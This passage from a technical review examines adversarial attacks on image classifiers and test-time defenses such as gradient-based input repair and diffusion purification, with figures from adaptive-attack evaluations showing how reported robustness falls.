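maximize over allowed δ: ‖F(zₙ, x + δ) − zₙ‖

Adding a term that preserves the correct label would make the attack harder to notice, since only the running time would change. The operator can limit the number of steps, but the classifier must then classify the input from an unsettled state, which may be less accurate.

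Researchers have measured slowdown attacks mainly on early-exit networks, which have several output layers and stop once one gives a reliable enough answer. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (2023) tested early-exit language classifiers. One of them, PABEE, stops when several successive outputs agree, which is similar to checking whether a state has settled.

The paper measures speed by "efficacy", which is close to 1 when most inputs leave at the first exit and close to 0 when most use the whole network. On clean text, the classifiers had an efficacy between 0.33 and 0.5. The paper's slowdown attack, WAFFLE, reduced PABEE's efficacy by 0.07 to 0.29, so in the worst cases it removed more than half of the benefit of stopping early.

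Ordinary attacks were much less effective at slowing classifiers down. Against another early-exit classifier, DeeBERT, they reduced accuracy by 7 to 25 points but had little effect on speed. A test that records only wrong labels can therefore miss the slowdown risk. *A Panda?* (2020), which introduced a slowdown attack on early-exit image classifiers, reports that the white-box version of the attack removed all the computational savings and that adversarial training was not an effective defense.

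The same risk applies to other adaptive stopping rules, including the learned halting in Fixed-Point Self-Attention. One remedy for equilibrium models is to build in a limit on how slowly they can converge. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato, 2026) restructured a DEQ so that the forward and backward computations are guaranteed to converge. On CIFAR-10, the restructured model ran up to 4.75 times faster, with a small loss of accuracy. If such a design keeps *a* at or below a known value for every image, it limits how many steps an attacker can force and how far the fixed point can move.

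## Repairing the input with the classifier's own gradients

A defender who knows the correct label y can run FGSM backward, moving every value of the attacked input x′ in the direction that lowers the loss:

repaired input = x′ − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x′, y))

For a linear classifier, this removes the attack completely. Deep networks also respond strongly to gradients computed from the correct label. *Guided Perturbations* (Sankaranarayanan, Jain and Lim, 2017) used these gradients to adjust ordinary photographs for a network that labels every pixel, which greatly improved its labeling. But a defender doesn't have the correct label at test time.

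### The linear case without the label

The linear classifier from the start of this report shows what goes wrong. A positive score is correct, and FGSM at 8/255 shifts the score by 0.96, so an image's clean score of +0.30 falls to −0.66. The defender can compute the gradient for the predicted label and take a step of the same size toward or away from that label.

| Image | Score | After a step toward the predicted class | After a step away from it |
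|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | −0.66 (wrong) | −1.62 (wrong) | +0.30 (right) |
| Clean | +0.30 (right) | +1.26 (right) | −0.66 (wrong) |

A gradient step toward the predicted class never changes the label, so it cannot correct an error. A step away from that class undoes the attack, but on the clean image it is exactly the step FGSM would have taken. If the defender always steps away, an attacker could leave the clean image unchanged and the repair would cause the misclassification.

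The defender can't tell from the score which case applies, because a clean image of the other class can also score −0.66. The defender therefore needs either a detector for attacked images or a second signal that points toward the right label. Most of the methods below look for such a signal and, like online purification, follow it in small signed steps.

### Guided perturbations

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' method uses the network's most likely class at each pixel in place of the true label. It computes the gradient with respect to the input, changes the input by one step and runs the network again. The printed formula adds the gradient of the loss, which would lower confidence in the predictions, but the paper's derivation uses the gradient of the class probability, so the step goes toward the predicted labels.

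Such a step can correct a mistake here, unlike in the linear example, because neighboring pixels' labels depend on overlapping parts of the image. If the network labels most of an animal "cow" and one patch of it "horse", strengthening the "cow" labels also changes the evidence for the patch. On 346 validation images, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 62.1% to 64.7% for one network, and further rounds added little.

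A classifier that gives the whole image one label has no neighboring labels to use. For such classifiers, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found the three training images with the most similar features and used gradients for their classes. Accuracy rose from 98.92% to 99.15% on MNIST and from 76.31% to 76.95% on CIFAR-10. They call the behavior "self-corrective" but tested it only on clean images. An attacker who changes an image's features also changes which training images match it most closely, so the method has no obvious protection against adversarial inputs.

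### Five defenses under adaptive attack

Later researchers built defenses on the same idea. Croce and colleagues attacked five of them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with these results:

| Defense | What the repair does | Reported robust accuracy | Under Croce and colleagues' attack | Static network | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversaries | Raises confidence in the first label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
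| Hedge defense | Raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Contrastive repair | Restores agreement between altered copies | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| AID-Purifier | Makes the image look clean to a discriminator | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| ATLD+ | Makes the image look clean to a discriminator, in one step | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |

The time is relative to the static network. Only the last defense beat its own static network, which had almost no robustness.

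### More confidence in the first label

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-adversaries*, step toward the predicted class. If ŷ is the network's first label for x, their defense looks for a change γ that makes the network more confident in it:

γ = argmin L(f(x + γ), ŷ)

The repair takes two signed steps of 0.15 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, so it can change a pixel value by up to 0.30, more than nine times the attacker's budget. It is meant to move images away from the decision boundary, where they are easy to misclassify. But the attacker acts before the repair, so a successful attack determines ŷ, and the repair then makes the network more confident in the wrong label.

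This defense raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.53% to 79.21% without reducing its clean accuracy. The true robust accuracy must be lower than 79.21%, because AutoAttack had already found images within the perturbation budget that fooled the undefended network on almost 40% of the test set, and apart from rare numerical errors, the same images fool the defended network.

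Alfarra and colleagues recognize that any input that fools the base network also fools their classifier. The base network's robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on their classifier's, not a lower bound as they conclude. Since the defense also leaves correct labels unchanged, the two classifiers are equally robust.

AutoAttack did worse on the defended network because that network's predictions had nearly 100% confidence almost everywhere. The cross-entropy loss is then close to zero and almost flat, which causes numerical problems for PGD and other attacks that use the class scores. RayS uses only the label, so the extra confidence doesn't affect it. In Croce and colleagues' test, RayS reduced the accuracy of both the defended and the static network to 66.6%. Alfarra and colleagues had also tried label-only attacks, but measured 86.0% accuracy for both networks, close to the clean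 accuracy of 88.0%, which suggests that the attacks had not run for long enough.

A first-pass attack is the right test for this particular method. Its revision never changes the label, so attacks that go through the whole defense can't be any stronger.

Alfarra and colleagues argue that white-box attackers are unrealistic because commercial services hide their weights. They report much larger gains against attackers who can only send queries. On a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, the defense raised accuracy from 4.8% to 72.7% under an attack with 10,000 queries per image. They also prove that the defense increases the number of queries that SimBA, a simple attack that reads the scores, needs to reach a given precision. The proof assumes that the defense steps along the same direction that the attack is testing. More importantly, the result covers only one method of searching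 for adversarial images, and the defense does not reduce how many of these images exist. An attacker can switch to RayS or use adversarial images made for another model.

### The hedge defense

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, do not rely on the first label. Their hedge defense starts from a random point near the input and takes 20 signed steps to raise the loss for all C classes at once:

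maximize over allowed d: Σ_c L(f(x + d), c)

Raising the sum of the losses over all classes pushes the prediction away from an even split. It can't lower confidence in every class, because the probabilities must add up to 1. With two classes, the sum is 1.39 when both probabilities are 50%, and 2.41 when they are 90% and 10%. For C classes, the sum equals C times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution and the prediction, plus a constant.

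In the linear example this gives the same result as anti-adversaries. The sum of losses is lowest at a score of zero and rises on both sides, so an image at −0.66 moves further into the wrong class. The hedge defense can work only if the classes differ in their loss surfaces. Wu and colleagues argue that adversarial training flattens the surface for the true class but leaves it steep for the false classes. The false classes then dominate the gradient and lose the most confidence, which leaves more for the true class.

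With the most robust network they tested, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 66.16% to 72.66%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.10% to 90.62%. Accuracy under Square Attack rose more, from 71.76% to 83.30%. When they counted an image as misclassified if any of nine attacks succeeded, accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, from 66.15% to 68.61%.

Their results with random noise help explain the difference between attacks. Wu and colleagues added noise of up to 8/255 to attacked images from a network with no adversarial training:

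| Attack | Accuracy before noise | Accuracy after noise |
|---|---|---|
| FAB | 0.04% | 84.37% |
| DeepFool | 0.83% | 74.57% |
| Square Attack | 0.39% | 56.41% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% |

FAB and DeepFool look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack stops once it succeeds. Their images lie so close to the decision boundary that adding random noise restores the correct label for most of them. PGD keeps raising the loss until its steps run out, and neither noise nor the hedge defense restored the correct label for any of its images. A repair step that does well against the first three attacks may therefore be little better than random noise.

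Most of Wu and colleagues' tests used attacks transferred from the static network. They also built an adaptive attack equivalent to BPDA, which slightly reduced the defense's benefit on one network but did not account for the random starting point. Croce and colleagues added EoT with four runs per step and computed the attack on a version of the defense shortened from 20 steps to 5. They wrote their own implementation of the defense because no official code was available.

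On three adversarially trained networks, the hedge defense appeared to add 2.9, 6.3 and 9.1 percentage points of accuracy under transferred attacks. Against the stronger of the transferred and adaptive attacks on each image, it changed accuracy by −2.0, 0.0 and +0.2 points. For the first network, testing the defense on AutoAttack's default output, which includes unperturbed images, would have given 69.2% accuracy. Accuracy was 65.9% on images that stayed perturbed, and the adaptive attack lowered it to 61.0%.

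The 2017 work on guided perturbations also tested a version of this idea. One variant moved the image away from a uniform label distribution, which is the same as the hedge objective. On clean photographs it raised the segmentation score from 62.1% to 63.8%, second only to the main method. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues noted that when two classes have similar scores, the gradient pulls the image toward both. An image just across a decision boundary would have this problem.

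### Contrastive self-supervision

In *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, Mao, Chiquier and colleagues use a signal that does not depend on labels. They train a small network on top of the classifier's features with a contrastive loss, which is low when differently cropped and recolored copies of one image have similar features and copies of different images have dissimilar ones. Attacks on the classifier also raised this loss, although they did not target it. The repair adjusts the input over 40 steps to lower the loss again, and may change each pixel value by up to 16/255, twice the attacker's limit.

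The best network's accuracy rose from 60.22% to 67.79% under AutoAttack and from 60.90% to 63.83% under the C&W attack. AutoAttack again looked weaker than simpler attacks because it returned unperturbed images.

The repair does not reconstruct the original image very well. Among images that the repair returned to their original class, Mao and colleagues found that the repaired features were on average only about 10% closer to the clean ones than the attacked features had been. Many of these images were presumably just past the decision boundary, so a small change was enough to restore their class.

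Mao and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the defense. This attacker looks for an image x′ that is misclassified but has a low contrastive loss A, so that nothing seems to need repair:

maximize over allowed x′: L(f(x′), y) − λ · A(x′)

As λ rose from 0 to 10, the benefit of the repair disappeared, but the attack on the classifier also became weaker. The most damaging choice was λ = 0, the ordinary first-pass attack. Mao and colleagues call this a "lose-lose situation" for the attacker, and Shi and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about online purification. But both attacks ignore the label after repair. An image with a high contrastive loss also succeeds as an attack if the repair moves it to the wrong class.

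They also offer a proof, based on Fano's inequality, that the method raises the limits on accuracy. Fano's inequality bounds how well anyone can guess a label from a given amount of information. The theorem guarantees a strict improvement only in the upper limit, and raising that limit does not mean that a particular classifier gets closer to it.

Croce and colleagues attacked the label after repair, using BPDA and averaging over 16 runs. Accuracy fell to 58.4%, one point below the static network's. With the random choices fixed, it fell to 56.4%, so randomness accounted for about two points of the defense's apparent robustness.

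Croce and colleagues also found that the released code draws the "different images" for the contrastive loss from the same batch, so in an evaluation those images are under attack too. When they used a separate set that the attacker could not see or change, the repair no longer improved on the static network, even under transferred attacks. The reported gain may therefore have depended on having other attacked images to compare with.

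### A learned discriminator

A network trained to recognize attacks provides a more direct signal. *AID-Purifier* (Hwang, Lee and Rhee, 2021) attaches a small discriminator to a trained classifier. The discriminator takes features from an early layer and a late one, because a perturbation's effect tends to grow as it passes through the network, and estimates the probability that the image is adversarial. The method then repairs the image with signed gradient steps that lower this probability.

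A discriminator trained only to separate clean images from strong attacks might not give useful gradients for the images in between. Hwang and colleagues therefore extend each PGD perturbation beyond its normal length, train the discriminator on a random point between the clean image and the extended one, and set the target to match that point's position along the line. The discriminator's output then changes gradually along the line, which gives the repair a gradient to follow.

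The method adds little training time, since the discriminator for CIFAR-10 took 15 minutes to train. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy only from 51.64% to 52.65% for a standard adversarially trained network and from 0.00% to 1.35% for a network without adversarial training. The gain was much larger on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where accuracy rose from 22.63% to 49.85%.

Hwang and colleagues' own adaptive attack combined the classification loss with the discriminator's output on the unrepaired image, and it did no better than an ordinary attack. Croce and colleagues attacked the repaired image with APGD and BPDA:

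| Network and attack | CIFAR-10 (budget 8/255) | CIFAR-100 (budget 8/255) | SVHN (budget 12/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static network | 49.3% | 23.3% | 10.5% |
| AID-Purifier, direct attack | 43.8% | 18.2% | 29.1% |
| AID-Purifier, transferred attack | 56.0% | 32.3% | 62.0% |

On SVHN the defense still helped, although a longer attack with ten restarts reduced robust accuracy from 29.1% to 25.0%. The static network there was unusually weak. Croce and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training can reach more than 40% on the same task, so a better static network would have improved robustness more than the repair did.

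On the two CIFAR datasets, the repair lowered accuracy by more than five points. An attacker who can influence the repair gains something like a larger budget, because the defender moves the image a second time. In the linear example, FGSM lowers an image's score from 1.50 to 0.54, which is still classified correctly. If the attacker could also make a repair of 8/255 go entirely the wrong way, the score would fall to −0.42. Real attackers control the direction only partly, but the same arithmetic applies to any defense in this group. With contrastive repair, the image that reaches the classifier can differ from the original by 24/255.

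Qian and colleagues (2021) trained a discriminator jointly with the classifier and repaired inputs in a single step of up to twice the attacker's budget. The results for their static network were already misleading, since its accuracy was 65.40% under the C&W attack but 7.7% under Croce and colleagues' APGD. Attacks transferred from that network were also weaker than those from a different, adversarially trained one, which suggests that the static network's gradients were poor. Because the repair is one differentiable step, Croce and colleagues could attack the full defense directly. With 100 restarts, they reduced its accuracy from the reported 65.07% to 12.6%.

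### A trained feedback controller

Another approach, proposed by Rafid and Sandu (2023) in *Adversarial Training Using Feedback Loops*, is to learn the correction. The idea comes from control theory, where a controller compares a system's output with a reference value and adjusts the input to reduce the difference. Here the controller is a second network that takes the classifier's output and produces a correction with the same dimensions as the image. The system subtracts this correction from the image and classifies the result. PGD attacks during training go through the whole loop, and both networks learn from clean and attacked images together. This is sounder than adding a repair step to a finished classifier.

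The analogy with control theory is imperfect because a thermostat has a target temperature, while a classifier at test time has no reference label. The controller therefore receives the prediction but not its error. Ten class probabilities are not enough to identify a perturbation of 3,072 values, or to distinguish an attacked image from a clean one that produces the same output. A second version also gave the controller features from the classifier's last block, but this improved the results by less than half a point on CIFAR-10.

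The table compares standard adversarial training with the first version of the controller, using 100 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Network and dataset | Standard, clean | Standard, PGD | Controller, clean | Controller, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.3% | 48.1% | 84.7% | 59.5% |
| WRN-32-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 48.8% | 93.6% | 72.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 54.1% | 30.0% | 55.0% | 30.1% |
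| WRN-32-10, CIFAR-100 | 72.0% | 45.6% | 71.9% | 45.3% |

The WRN-32-10 result on CIFAR-10 would be remarkable if it held up, because it is within three points of the static record, which required a very large network. But the same network gained nothing on CIFAR-100, and a general mechanism for correcting errors should not stop working when the number of classes changes. Rafid and Sandu suggest that the controller's design may need to suit the task.

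The evaluation used FGSM, PGD, C&W and PGD with momentum, but not AutoAttack, a transfer attack or a gradient-free attack. The loop is short and differentiable, so its gradients may well be sound, but the CIFAR-10 figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy from a narrow set of attacks. Running the classifier and controller several times in a row did not improve robust accuracy much, so most of the gain comes from a single correction and the joint training.

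### Re-attacking images that a detector has flagged

The remaining option from the linear case is to step away from the predicted class only when a detector has found an attack. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) builds a defense on this option. Its motivating example is a self-driving car that detects tampering with a stop sign. The car must still identify the sign as a stop sign, because ignoring it and braking at every suspicious sign are both dangerous.

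The method assumes that every image it receives is adversarial, so the current label must be wrong. It then attacks the image again:

1. It records the current label and computes the gradient of the loss for that label.
2. It moves the image in the direction that lowers confidence in the label.
3. It checks the label, and continues until the label changes or a step limit runs out.
4. It returns the new label as the corrected answer.

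In the FGSM version, the method computes the gradient once and moves further and further along that line. The BIM version recomputes the gradient at each step. The DeepFool version estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class and heads for the nearest one. If f_k is the score for class k and f_a the score for the current label, that distance is approximately

|f_k − f_a| / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_a‖

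None of the versions needs training, and because the method stops when the label changes, the defender does not have to guess how strong the attack was. The method could hardly fail with only two classes, since a label known to be wrong leaves one alternative, but with more classes it succeeds only if the first new label it reaches is the correct one.

### Why re-attack works near the boundary

Morimoto and colleagues tested 1,000 successfully attacked images for each combination of dataset and attack. The method restored more than 90% of the labels in every combination of MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with seven untargeted attacks. On a speech command dataset it restored more than 97%. These are the results for some of the attacks on CIFAR-10, using DeepFool for the repair:

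| Attack | Euclidean length of attack | Euclidean length of repair | Alignment with the reversed attack | Labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.139 | 0.0032 | 0.37 | 99.1% |
| BIM | 0.270 | 0.0005 | 0.59 | 99.7% |
| C&W | 0.157 | 0.0003 | 0.98 | 99.8% |
| HopSkipJump | 0.468 | 0.0006 | 0.34 | 99.1% |
| LocalSearch | 5.756 | 0.0194 | 0.01 | 91.3% |

An alignment of 1 means the repair points exactly opposite to the attack, and 0 means the two are perpendicular. HopSkipJump and LocalSearch are black-box attacks, and LocalSearch changes a few pixels by large amounts.

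In every row, the repair is less than 0.5% as long as the attack, so it leaves nearly all of the perturbation in place. These attacks stopped almost exactly at the decision boundary, so the repair only had to cross back over it. The repair's direction hardly mattered. Against LocalSearch, it was almost perpendicular to the attack and still restored nine out of ten labels.

Morimoto and colleagues give a local argument for this. The smallest successful perturbation moves the input just inside the wrong class's region, where the original class is the nearest alternative. If all other classes are far less likely and the boundary is nearly straight, the problem reduces to two classes and a linear score. Changing the input to lower the wrong class's score then moves it straight back to the original class.

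In the comparison with random noise, taking the majority label over 25 copies of each image with a suitable noise level restored 98.8% of the labels after BIM on ImageNet. The wrong region there must be a narrow bulge with the original class on most sides, because a flat boundary would put about half of all random directions on the correct side. The same noise level restored only 26.6% of the labels after LocalSearch.

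### Why it fails further away

Suppose that, along a line starting at the clean image, the label is A up to a distance of 1, B from 1 to 2, and C beyond 2. If an attack stops at 1.01, the nearest other label is A, so re-attacking gives the right answer. If it stops at 1.9, the label is still B, but the nearest other label is C. If it stops at 2.01, the label is C and the nearest other label is B. In the last two cases, the method returns a wrong label even with a perfect detector.

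Targeted attacks produced such failures. Morimoto and colleagues chose target labels that the network had ranked from second to fifth for the original image. On CIFAR-10, re-attacking with DeepFool restored 96.6% of the labels when FGSM had targeted the second-ranked class, but only 27.1% for the third and 12.2% for the fifth. Picking one of the nine other labels at random would succeed 11.1% of the time. Iterative attacks took shorter paths to their targets, and the method restored 76% to 85% of the labels after these attacks, even for the fifth-ranked class.

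The FGSM attacks on the fifth-ranked class were very large, with an average Euclidean length of 9.2, or about 42/255 per value, which is five times the usual budget. Much smaller perturbations can still move an image far from the boundary. In Wu and colleagues' experiment on an undefended network, PGD at 8/255 pushed images so far into the wrong region that neither noise nor the hedge defense brought any of them back. The BIM perturbations in Morimoto and colleagues' untargeted tests had an average length of only 0.27, while an 8/255 budget allows about 1.7. Their success rates were therefore measured on attacks that stop early, and a fixed-budget PGD attack would be a much harder test.

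### The cost of false alarms

For a complete system, Morimoto and colleagues combined the method with a detector called A²D. It also attacks the input again, and flags an image as adversarial if its label changes after unusually few steps. They tried several versions, two of which gave these averages over four attacks on CIFAR-10, with DeepFool for the repair:

| Attack used by the detector | Attacked images detected | Attacked images with label restored | Clean images left alone |
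|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 95.3% | 90.4% | 85.7% |
| Boundary Attack | 77.5% | 74.5% | 96.4% |

When the detector flags a clean image that the network classified correctly, the repair changes the label to a wrong one. The harm rate on these images is therefore the false alarm rate, 14.3% with the first detector and 3.6% with the second. If the network is right on every input except successful attacks, the system gains accuracy only when those attacks make up more than about 14% of inputs for the first detector and 5% for the second. Few systems face so many attacks in normal use, although a defender might accept the lower accuracy where a single successful attack would be very harmful.

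The detector and the repair also both rely on the adversarial image being close to the decision boundary, so an attack that pushes the image further past it weakens both. There is a sign of this in the CIFAR-10 results, where FGSM produced longer perturbations than the other gradient attacks and the second detector caught only 52.4% of FGSM images, compared with more than 96% for BIM and C&W.

Morimoto and colleagues report no attack designed for the combined system. One candidate is a PGD attack that raises the loss as far as the budget allows, which would take images past the range where detection and repair work. Another would use the repair itself to cause the error. The attacker would move a clean image close to the decision boundary without crossing it, so that its label is still right but changes after very few steps. The detector would flag the image, and the repair would push it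 across the boundary. This would need a smaller perturbation than an ordinary attack, and the static classifier would have labeled the image correctly. The attack on ATAC that deliberately triggers its correction is similar.

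## Purifying the input with a generative model

If a defense repairs an input by following the classifier's own gradients, an attack on the classifier can also disrupt the repair. A generative model provides a more independent signal, because it learns what ordinary images look like without learning to label them. Purification replaces the input with a similar image that is more likely under the generative model. An attacker can still compute gradients through this model, but doing so takes a lot of memory and is easy to get wrong. Early tests therefore greatly overestimated the robustness of these defenses.

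### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, learns to remove random noise from pictures. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used pretrained models of this kind to repair attacked images. Their method, DiffPure, works as follows:

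1. It adds random noise to the input, up to a chosen level t*.
2. The diffusion model removes noise step by step, from t* back to zero.
3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

The classifier needs no retraining, and the purifier does not depend on any particular attack. The first step is

noised image = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · n

where x′ is the input, n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 toward 0 as t* rises. With a common schedule of 1,000 noising steps, stopping after 100 makes α about 0.90. The image keeps 95% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models normally use. That is more than five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows.

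The noise alone doesn't hide the attack, though. In the linear classifier whose weights all have size 0.01, noise at this level typically shifts the score by about 0.09, while FGSM at 8/255 shifts it by 0.96. The denoising model therefore has to leave the perturbation out when it rebuilds the image.

The noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation, but if it is too strong, the model has to generate so much of the picture that it may produce an object of another class. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied the number of noising steps from 30 to 300 on CIFAR-10. As the number of steps increased, clean accuracy fell throughout, while robust accuracy rose at first. At 300 steps, the image keeps 63% of its contrast, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.78.

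Nie and colleagues present two theorems about this trade-off. The first shows that if clean and attacked images go through the same noising process, their distributions never move further apart as the noise increases. The same is true of any two sets of images, such as cats and dogs, so the noise also erases differences between classes. Purification can therefore help only if the noise removes the adversarial perturbation faster than it removes the features that identify the class.

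The second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean image x. With high probability,

‖purified − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

where γ grows with the noise level and the constants C₁ and C₂ do not. The first term is the full length of the perturbation, and the other two grow with the noise. The bound is therefore lowest when the defense adds no noise and does nothing. It limits the damage that purification can do, but it does not show that purification removes any of the perturbation.

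### Better gradients, lower accuracy

Yoon and colleagues proposed a related defense in 2021. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the image, then takes ten steps, using a trained "score" network to find the direction that makes the image more probable. It repeats this for ten separate draws of noise and averages the classifier's probabilities. They reported 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their strongest attack used EoT to handle the noise and BPDA to replace the purification steps with the identity function.

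Croce and colleagues pointed out that this replacement was unnecessary, since every purification step is a differentiable pass through the score network. They used the real gradients, averaged over 200 draws of noise, and cut accuracy to 33.7% in ten attack steps. Lee and Kim later tested the same defense and found almost the same gap, with 66.91% accuracy under BPDA and 33.48% with real gradients. The classifier scored 0.0% without purification, so the defense did add some robustness, but it took 176 times the computation.

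Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with full gradients to avoid this problem. Storing the intermediate results of every denoising step would have taken too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the denoising equation and needs only a constant amount of memory. They reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, up to 5.44 points better than the adversarially trained networks they compared it with. Later papers quote either 70.64% or 71.29%, probably because Nie and colleagues tested more than one classifier.

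The adjoint gradient is exact in theory, but in practice, like the exact formula for deep equilibrium models, it depends on how well the numerical solver works. Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate, a shorter denoising process that removes the same total noise in fewer steps. The shorter process fits in memory, so standard software can differentiate through it directly. They used it only to compute the attack and measured accuracy on DiffPure itself:

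| Attack on DiffPure (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Gradient through the purifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Identity function | 81.45% |
| PGD with EoT | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Shorter surrogate | 63.60% |
| PGD with EoT | Shorter surrogate | 46.84% |

Changing only the gradient lowered accuracy by 27.5 points. BPDA was the weakest attack, although it was then the usual one against purifiers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images, so the identity function that BPDA substitutes for them approximates them poorly. It works better for blurring or JPEG compression, which change an image only slightly.

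The same correction lowered the results for other defenses. GDMP, a guided diffusion purifier, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%, and DISCO, which rebuilds images without diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero. Lee and Kim also attacked Kang and colleagues' stable neural ODE by differentiating directly through its solver. Its accuracy fell to 49.28%, more than four points below that of the static network without the stable layer.

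*ADBM* (2024) reports a further small drop in DiffPure's accuracy under attack. Its attack on the full process reduced accuracy to 45.83%, compared with 51.13% under Lee and Kim's procedure in the same comparison. Two groups working separately have now put DiffPure at about 46%, far above an undefended network but almost 30 percentage points below the static record.

### Repeated attempts and other budgets

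DiffPure's random noise changes with every run, so the same attacked image can get the right label on one run and a wrong label on the next. The figures above are averages over such runs, but an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs only one misclassification. If each submission independently has a 10% chance of being misclassified, the chance of at least one error in ten attempts is 65%.

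DiffHammer, a 2024 attack, counts errors in this way. It also searches the many purification paths that the noise can produce for those that are easiest to exploit. In *FlowPure*, Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) used DiffHammer with ten submissions per image, and the robustness of every purifier they tested fell sharply. They described it as the strongest adaptive attack on diffusion purification at the time. Results under the ten-submission rule aren't directly comparable to DiffPure's 46%, because part of any drop comes from the extra attempts.

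A defender can reduce this weakness by purifying several copies of the image and taking a majority vote. Kassis and colleagues' DiffBreak (2025) tests purifiers under such a vote. It also includes an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by perceptual similarity rather than the size of each pixel change. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack left 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version of DiffPure and for a purifier that denoises in a single step. This result shows that a purifier can fail completely against changes that resemble natural variation in images, but it does not establish DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255 because the perturbations can exceed that limit.

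Attackers may not need gradients from the purifier they are targeting. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness as the main obstacles to attacking diffusion purifiers. Wang and colleagues avoided most of these by running PGD with EoT on a small diffusion purifier that denoises in only three steps, then transferring the images to other purifiers. At 4/255 on 500 ImageNet-style photographs, the transferred images fooled a classifier protected by DiffPure 63.6% of the time. Images made by running DiffHammer and DiffBreak on the same small purifier fooled the classifier 47.2% and 53.0% of the time, respectively.

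For comparison, ordinary PGD run on the classifier alone succeeded against DiffPure on only 6.0% of images. The transferred images succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across eight purifiers and the undefended classifier. All these systems used the same classifier, which the attacker also had, so transfer to a system with an unknown classifier would probably be harder.

### Why purification helps at all

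Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that DiffPure moves attacked images farther from the originals, which counts against the natural explanation that its remaining robustness comes from bringing them closer. On CIFAR-10, PGD images lay at an average Euclidean distance of 1.08 from the clean images before purification and 3.64 after it. A version with no randomness in the denoising steps also increased the distance, to 2.81. On a perceptual measure, too, the purified images were less similar to the clean ones than the attacked images were.

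A weaker version of the explanation is that purified images look more like clean images as a group, even if each one moves away from its own original. Liu and Wei found that purification brought the two groups closer on a standard measure. But across purifiers and noise levels, robustness was not reliably higher when the groups were closer.

They separated the effect of randomness from that of purification by running PGD in three ways against a diffusion purifier with 100 noising steps. When the attack and the test used different random draws, accuracy was 71.9%. Averaging the gradient with EoT lowered it to 59.3%. When they fixed the draws so that the attack and the test used the same ones, accuracy fell to 23.7%. On ImageNet at 4/255, using BPDA, the figures were 63.7%, 59.0% and 29.5%.

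EoT recovers only part of the difference because it finds a perturbation that works fairly well across many draws, while each test uses one draw. In this sense it is a kind of transfer attack. The correlation between the best perturbations for two different draws was only 0.08, and between the EoT perturbation and the best one for the test draw it was 0.17. Liu and Wei found that an ordinary classifier's accuracy drops abruptly once a perturbation points closely enough in the harmful direction, so a poorly aligned attack mostly fails.

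They describe the whole gap between random and fixed draws as gradient masking. That goes too far, because an attacker normally can't know the draws in advance. A single perturbation has to work against whatever noise comes up, which is harder than attacking a known draw even with perfect gradients. The true accuracy against such an attacker therefore lies between the purifier's fixed-draw robustness and its lowest accuracy under an averaged attack. Lee and Kim's averaged attack left a similar purifier with 46.84% accuracy, so Liu and Wei's 59.3% is probably a loose upper bound. Fixed draws are still the better test of whether the purification works.

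*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used a similar test with known random draws and concluded that these purifiers rely on randomness to evade the attack and cannot remove perturbations. Liu and Wei cite its result for DiffPure as 16.8%. They report 23.7% themselves and take a milder view of it, since an ordinary classifier without purification has almost no robustness at this budget.

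They attribute the remaining robustness to compression. With fixed draws, purification moves the clean image to a new position and pulls nearby images toward it. A neighborhood of radius 1.00 shrank to radius 0.24. An 8/255 perturbation would then affect the classifier about as much as a 2/255 perturbation does without purification. The label stays correct if the classifier recognizes the moved image and the shrunken perturbation is too small to cross a decision boundary.

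Liu and Wei tested this account by using the amount of shrinkage and the classifier's sensitivity to predict accuracy with fixed draws. For three versions of the purifier, they predicted 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, and measured 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9% under PGD. Shrinkage also increased with noise, and the standard version's accuracy with fixed draws rose from 8.6% after 50 noising steps to 35.3% after 150.

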